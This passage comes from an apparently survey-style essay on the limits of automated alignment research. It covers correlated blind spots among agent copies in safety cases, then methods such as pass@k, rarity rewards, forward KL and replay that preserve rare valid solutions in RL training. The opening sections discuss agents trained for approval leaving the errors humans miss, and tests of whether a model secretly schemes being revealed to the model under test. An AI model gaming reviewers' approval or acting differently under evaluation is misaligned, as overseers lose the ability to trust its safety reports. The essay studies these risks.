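Someone eventually has to combine many pieces of safety research into a decision about a particular system, for example through a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone.

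Their argument starts from tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Examples include deciding how much a safety test result implies about a model's behaviour after release, and working out how far several pieces of evidence depend on one another. Reviewers will miss some errors in such work, and training agents to win human approval tends to leave the errors that people are least likely to notice.

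The mistakes may also be unlike human ones. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that someone is checking whether it schemes. If several copies of the agent did the same, all their tests would share that defect.

Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that provide evidence that a new model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. Together, the papers are strong evidence if they are independent. But all ten might rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and one mistake in that theory could undermine them all. Agents are especially likely to share assumptions because they may have the same weights, training data and training process. They might all find a line of reasoning that questioned the theory improbable.

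The effect can be very large. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw, and each analysis misses a flaw 20% of the time but never raises a false alarm. In the first case, the misses are independent. In the second, there is a 15% chance that the flaw is in a blind spot shared by every analysis, and each analysis misses a flaw outside the blind spot about 6% of the time, so the overall miss rate is still about 20%.

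| Analyses that all find no flaw | Chance of a flaw if misses are independent | Chance of a flaw with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 13% |
| 10 | about 1 in 10 million | 13% |

Ten analyses with the shared blind spot are hardly better than one. A reviewer who treated them as independent would be almost certain that the system was sound, even though the chance of a flaw was about one in eight. Each analysis would look no less reliable than it would without the blind spot.

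The invented numbers show what correlation can do, not how strong it is among real agents. The full argument, from narrow search to a missed safety problem, has several steps, and researchers have measured only some of them:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Agents left to choose crowd onto the same safety projects | Measured in Fantl's summary of 120 agents |
| Models accept their own errors more readily than other models' errors | Measured on questions about medical images |
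| Copies of an agent overlook the same flaw in a safety argument | Inferred |
| Reviewers treat the copies' agreement as independent evidence | Inferred |
| The flaw goes unnoticed because the search favours likely reasoning | Inferred |

None of these studies traces a missed safety argument to likelihood-guided search. If ten agents overlooked the same objection, the cause might instead be a gap in their training data, or that they were all given the same prompt or the same few papers. In that case, a search that kept improbable lines of reasoning might also miss the objection.

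Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that could fill part of the gap. One team has an agent hide errors in a set of research papers, and another team uses agents to help find them. If each agent missed 20% of the errors and their misses were independent, ten agents would almost never all miss the same one. The number of errors all ten missed would therefore measure how strongly their misses were correlated. Repeating the test with different models, prompts and search methods could help identify the cause of any correlation.

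Agents sometimes catch their own mistakes. According to Maier, 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory of the 936-agent project publicly corrected their own claims before publication. But the project's agents could check results by running code, which cannot show that a safety argument has left out a possibility.

### Cheap copies, familiar methods and human direction

Duplicated work may not matter much if agents are cheap. In the August study, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, so a laboratory could run an agent for 37 hours for the price of one researcher-hour. Some repetition is also useful, because a second run can show that the first result was luck.

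*Fab: How to do alignment research at scale* argues that human attention limits the whole system, because alignment researchers would have to review the agents' reports. It estimates that there are a few thousand of these researchers at most, perhaps 30 of them highly productive. Adding more agents doesn't fix a shared omission, since a hundred copies with the same blind spot would all miss the same things.

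Another reply is that familiar methods are often enough. The agents in the August study made progress on all ten failures, mostly by varying published techniques. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Trained on about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model.

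Convergence can also mean that an idea is good. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both centered on training the model to give the same honest answer with and without pressure from the user. A search that avoided this popular approach would have lost time.

But these successes all involve failures that people had already recognised and could measure. Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, which leaves the agents with nothing to optimise. Someone has to think of the failure first, and unusual reasoning could be most valuable at that stage.

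People can also set the directions themselves. In the April experiment, nine loose directions were enough to keep nine agents varied. Setting directions works less well if the agents soon return to their favourite approach, as they did in August, or if there are too many agents for people to direct. Bowkis and colleagues add that judging whether a body of research is broad enough is itself one of the hard-to-check tasks. Human researchers share assumptions too. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a light-carrying aether without good evidence for it.

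Giving agents different research directions also guarantees variety only in the ways people thought to specify. One agent might study honesty tests and another a model's internal activations, while both assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as after release.

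## Methods for keeping unusual valid lines

Developers can try to protect unusual valid lines of reasoning during training, when a model generates attempts, or when a person or program chooses among those attempts. Of the two training methods described earlier, blending a trained model's late layers with an early checkpoint recovered some lost Countdown solutions, and Bayesian Boundary Gating kept pass@256 from falling by concentrating updates on problems the model seldom solves. Many other proposals change the reward.

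### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Ordinary RLVR rewards each attempt separately, while pass@k training rewards a set of k attempts if at least one is correct. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives each rollout the average advantage of all possible sets of k rollouts in its batch that contain it.

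In a batch of eight rollouts with six correct, only one of the 28 pairs is entirely wrong, so there is little left to improve when k = 2. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.19, compared with 0.58 in GRPO. When k = 4, every set of four contains a correct rollout, so the batch has no effect. This should slow the loss of rare solutions on problems the model already solves.

Pass@k training still gives all correct rollouts for the same problem the same advantage. In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) point out that for any one problem, the pass@k gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the model's success rate. Pass@k training therefore changes the relative weight of problems, but not of correct solutions to the same problem. With k = 8, a problem that the model solves 5% of the time gets about 89 times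 the weight of one that it solves half the time. Barakat and colleagues prove that this can lower pass@1, because problems share the model's parameters and an update that helps with hard problems may hurt performance on easier ones.

The table shows pass@1 and pass@k on Enigmata, a collection of puzzles, for two Qwen2.5 models:

| Training | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% / 10.1% | 10.9% / 21.6% |
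| Pass@1 | 12.9% / 21.3% | 45.2% / 56.0% |
| Pass@k | 17.9% / 29.8% | 44.5% / 57.4% |
| Pass@k, then pass@1 | 30.8% / 40.6% | 46.8% / 57.9% |

Compared with pass@1 training, pass@k training lowered the larger model's pass@1 by 0.7 points and raised its pass@k by 1.4 points. The smaller model improved on both measures. Much of its further gain in the last row came from one type of puzzle, cryptography, on which pass@1 rose from 14.0% to 96.9%. Chen and colleagues also found more token entropy and more varied wrong answers under pass@k training, but neither finding shows whether the model kept different correct methods.

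When solutions have graded scores, training can reward the best score in a set of attempts, an objective called max@k. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) is an early method of this type. In the earlier example, a safe approach always scores 0.8, while a risky one scores 1.0 in one attempt out of ten and 0 otherwise. With sixteen attempts, the best score is 0.8 if the model always uses the safe approach and averages 0.81 if it always uses the risky one. If each attempt has a one-in-sixteen chance of using the safe approach, the average rises to 0.91, so max@16 rewards the model for keeping both.

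Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, reduce the noise in this kind of training. They credit each attempt with the average best score of sets that include it, minus the average best score of sets that leave it out. Compared with the earlier method, this raised pass@256 on five mathematics tests by an average of 5.2% for one small model and 2.4% for another. These tests have right-or-wrong answers, so the gains mean more problems solved, possibly without new approaches.

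### Extra reward for rare correct solutions

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, reward unusual solutions directly. A judge model sorts the rollouts for each problem by their overall method, and the software then divides each rollout's GRPO advantage according to how many rollouts share its method:

A_i = (R_i − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards) × 1 / f_i^α

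Here f_i is the number of rollouts that use the same method as rollout i, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose that in a batch of eight, five rollouts are correct by a common method, one is correct by a rare method, and two are wrong, each by a method of its own. With α = 1, the advantages are:

| Each rollout | GRPO | Rarity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Common correct | +0.58 | +0.12 |
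| Rare correct | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| Wrong | −1.73 | −1.73 |

Under GRPO, the common method gets five times as much total credit as the rare one, but with the rarity reward the totals are equal.

But the formula also divides the penalties for wrong attempts. If both wrong attempts had used the common method, seven rollouts would share it, and each wrong one would get only −0.25. A failed unusual attempt therefore receives seven times the penalty of a failed familiar one, which discourages methods that often fail before they work. The rare method also gets no credit from batches in which it does not appear.

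Hu and colleagues averaged pass@k over all k from 1 to 256 for a 7B model. On AIME problems, the average was 30.2% before training, 27.3% after ordinary GRPO and 33.5% after training with the rarity reward. On the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, the average with the rarity reward was 29.1%, the same as before training. They report no loss in pass@1, but a judge model with 32 or 72 billion parameters had to process every batch.

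They also checked by hand whether the model's methods had become more varied. For 20 AIME problems, they collected human solutions, merged those with the same core idea, and counted how many of the resulting methods the model used correctly in 32 attempts. The trained model used more methods than the original on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it used all five human methods, while the original used two.

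This is weak evidence of new strategies rather than just new wording. If training had no effect, all four differences would still point the same way one time in eight. The comparison was with the model before reinforcement learning, so it also does not show that the rarity reward beats GRPO on this measure. In Lee and colleagues' test, a similar reward did not stop the number of approaches from falling.

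### Penalties for dropping a solution

The KL penalty described earlier is reverse KL, which averages over responses from the trained policy q. Forward KL averages over responses from the reference model p instead:

Reverse: KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y))

Forward: KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

Suppose the reference model gives two correct solutions probabilities of 90% and 10%, and training moves probability from the second to the first:

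| Probability left for the second solution | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.071 | 0.144 |
| 0.1% | 0.100 | 0.367 |
| 0 | 0.105 | infinite |

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) bases its method, DPH-RL, on this difference. Li and colleagues overstate the problem when they argue that reverse KL pushes a policy towards a single solution, because the best policy under a reverse penalty keeps the original odds between correct solutions. But the penalty does little to stop training from drifting away from those odds. At their reverse KL weight of 0.01, losing the second solution completely incurs a penalty of about a thousandth of a reward point.

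DPH-RL first samples eight answers to each training question from the reference model. For one of the models tested, questions with at least six correct answers go into a protected set, where training only penalises divergence from the reference. The other questions get ordinary reinforcement learning with no penalty. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, trained to write database queries for questions from a set called Bird and tested on new Bird questions and on Spider, which uses other databases. Each cell gives accuracy with greedy decoding, then pass@16:

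| Training | Bird | Spider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% / 75.0% | 71.0% / 93.2% |
| GRPO | 58.5% / 67.7% | 73.0% / 80.6% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% / 71.8% | 71.0% / 80.6% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% / 71.6% | 77.4% / 85.7% |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% / 72.4% | 76.0% / 84.1% |
| Jensen–Shannon, no split | 57.4% / 76.6% | 71.8% / 90.3% |

Forward KL had no advantage over reverse KL on Bird, but its pass@16 on Spider was about five points higher. The variant in the last row gives stronger protection by using every question for both the reward and the penalty. It had the highest pass@16 of the trained models, but its greedy accuracy was below GRPO's on both tests.

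The infinite penalty probably doesn't explain these results. Jensen–Shannon divergence, a compromise between the two KLs, gives a penalty of only 0.036 for dropping the second solution completely, yet it worked about as well as forward KL. Training also uses stored samples from the reference instead of the full sum. With one stored answer per question, the 10% solution is stored only one time in ten. Regular practice on stored correct answers may matter more than the exact form of the penalty.

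Storing only correct answers also avoids a known drawback of forward KL, which can keep probability on low-reward responses (*Whatever Remains Must Be True*, 2025). Here, those would include the reference model's mistakes. However, DPH-RL protects answers only to questions that the reference model already answers reliably, so it does not help preserve a rare solution to a hard problem.

### Practising stored solutions

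A rarity reward cannot reinforce a solution method that no longer appears among the rollouts, as *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) points out. Replay methods therefore store correct solutions and keep training on them.

*EliteReplay* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) collects unusual valid solutions before reinforcement learning starts. For each of 1,000 database questions, a labelling model lists the approaches that might apply. The software picks an approach that has no stored solution yet, prompts the base model to solve the question that way, and runs the resulting query to check it. As in MAP-Elites, it stores at most one solution per approach. This search covered more than twice as many approaches as the initial samples did. Training then weights GRPO at 95% and reproducing the stored solutions at 5%.

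To measure what survived, Moussa and colleagues classified correct queries by their grammatical structure, such as whether a query joins two tables or nests one query inside another. On Bird, GRPO and three methods meant to preserve diversity or pass@k, including the forward version of DPH-RL, kept 34% to 39% of the base model's correct strategies. EliteReplay kept 62%. Three versions of the method show which parts matter:

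| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@128 | Correct strategies in 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EliteReplay | 52.5% | 74.8% | 9.1 |
| Replay of ordinary base-model samples | 51.7% | 75.6% | 7.4 |
| Imitation of the stored solutions, then GRPO | 56.9% | 68.5% | 3.0 |

GRPO alone also produced 3.0 strategies, so practising varied solutions before reinforcement learning had no lasting effect on variety. Continued practice preserved variety, but pass@1 was 4.4 points lower than in the last row. The first two rows have nearly the same pass@128 but different numbers of strategies, so pass@128 alone would not have shown the benefit of searching for untried approaches.

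Two queries can differ in structure and still express the same idea, so a test with ambiguous questions gives better evidence that the variety is useful. For instance, "employees of a department" may mean current employees or everyone who has ever worked there. In 128 attempts, EliteReplay covered both meanings on 27.0% of questions. The best of the other trained models did so on 14.2%, and the base model on 37.0%.

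d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, build the store during training. Their method, Re:Max, saves the first correct example of each new solution and practises all the saved solutions equally often. On five kinds of task, a model with half a billion parameters reached a pass@8 90% higher than with a variant of GRPO, and the effective number of different solutions was 1.9 times as high. In some of these tasks, such as colouring a graph, a different solution means a different final answer, which the model could reach by the same reasoning. As d'Aliberti and colleagues acknowledge, replay can only keep solutions that sampling has found.

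### Asking a model for alternatives

People who cannot retrain a model can sample more often, but this may add little. d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 512 responses from GPT-5.6 Sol for each of several Python problems, which had several hundred valid outputs on average, and found between one and four of those outputs. Responses from two different models together covered more solutions than responses from either model alone.

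A prompt can also ask for several answers in one response, with a probability for each. The user can then draw from the list or try the less probable answers first. Each answer is generated with the earlier ones in context, so repeats are less likely than with independent rollouts. But the probabilities are also generated text, and models are poor at producing random numbers, so drawing by those probabilities may not match the model's real distribution. The answers may also differ only in wording.

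Asking a model for a different valid method without naming one can fail even when others exist. It barely helped Zhou and Li's trained Countdown model. More specific prompts have worked better, such as those that assigned topics in IdeaTaste and named approaches in EliteReplay. These experiments used different models and tasks, but they suggest that prompts work better when they supply the alternative, which is possible only if someone has already thought of it.

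### Restarting research agents

A research agent's own history can also keep it working on its first idea. Papailiopoulos and colleagues propose fork-and-flush to escape the "idea basins" in which separate runs get stuck. A run begins with four copies of the agent. Each copy gets about 6% of the budget, then the software keeps the one with the highest score and discards the others. After a third of the budget, and again after two thirds, the software makes four new copies and repeats the selection. Each new copy has all the files produced so far but an empty chat history.

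Fork-and-flush was tested on 13 long tasks with exact scores, such as packing shapes and speeding up code. Each task's scores were rescaled from 0 to 1. Fork-and-flush averaged 0.78, compared with 0.47 for a single run and 0.54 for the best of four independent runs on the same total budget. These are relative gains of 66.0% and 44.4%. It had the highest average on 12 of the 13 tasks.

The rescaling makes small differences look large. On one task, the average raw score rose only from 72.59 for a single run to 72.81, while on another it doubled from 24.6 to 49.5. The method uses about 54% of its budget on copies that it later discards. On 11 of the tasks, copying and clearing the chat together scored 0.71, copying alone scored 0.57, clearing the chat alone scored 0.55, and using neither scored 0.45.

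To check whether agents changed approach, the study used a language model to rewrite each program as a description of what it does, then judge which descriptions were most alike. In one packing run, one of the four fresh copies switched to a very different approach and the other three stayed close to the old one. The run finished at 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for single runs. That copy changed its strategy and not just its code, but the new approach was not necessarily improbable for the model. It might have been a common choice that the old conversation had discouraged. An approach that needs more than 6% of the budget to show its value would probably still lose.

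### Spreading ideas across a community

Assigning different directions to agents is one way to spread them out, but human researchers need ideas that suit their skills. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, present DivAlign, which proposes a set of directions for each researcher based on a profile of their earlier work. It then chooses one direction per researcher by the highest value of

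fit − λ × (similarity to the closest direction already chosen),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty for repetition. Suppose λ is 0.1 and a researcher has two candidates, one with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.9, and the other with a fit of 0.78 and a similarity of 0.4. Their values are 0.71 and 0.74, so DivAlign chooses the second.

For 95 AI researchers, the average similarity between each chosen direction and its nearest neighbour fell from 0.663 without DivAlign's penalty to 0.608 with it, and the directions kept 99.9% of their fit score. However, a language model scored the fit. The similarity measure relies on embeddings, so the drop may reflect different subjects more than different ways of thinking. DivAlign can only choose from directions that the model has already proposed, and nobody tested whether the less repetitive set led to better research.

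### Recognising the valid line

All these methods except DivAlign had an outside check in their main tests, such as a known answer, a query that could be run or an exact score. Without such a check, a more varied search may produce the valid line but still fail to select it.

Take the earlier example of nine agents that either share a favourite among eleven families of ideas or receive nine different families, and suppose that only one unusual family would work. Each agent submits one proposal, and an outside check or a judge picks the best of the nine. The judges in the table are as accurate at comparing two proposals as the experts (77%) and the best model (60%) in Baig and colleagues' test. If judging errors are random and normally distributed, the chance of ending up with the working idea is roughly:

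| How the winner is chosen | Shared favourite | Assigned families |
|---|---|---|
| Outside check | 24% | 82% |
| Judge who is right on 77% of pairs | 9% | 31% |
| Judge who is right on 60% of pairs | 4% | 15% |

Variety adds 58 percentage points with an outside check but only about 11 with the weaker judge. The gain would be even smaller if the judge consistently underrated unfamiliar ideas.
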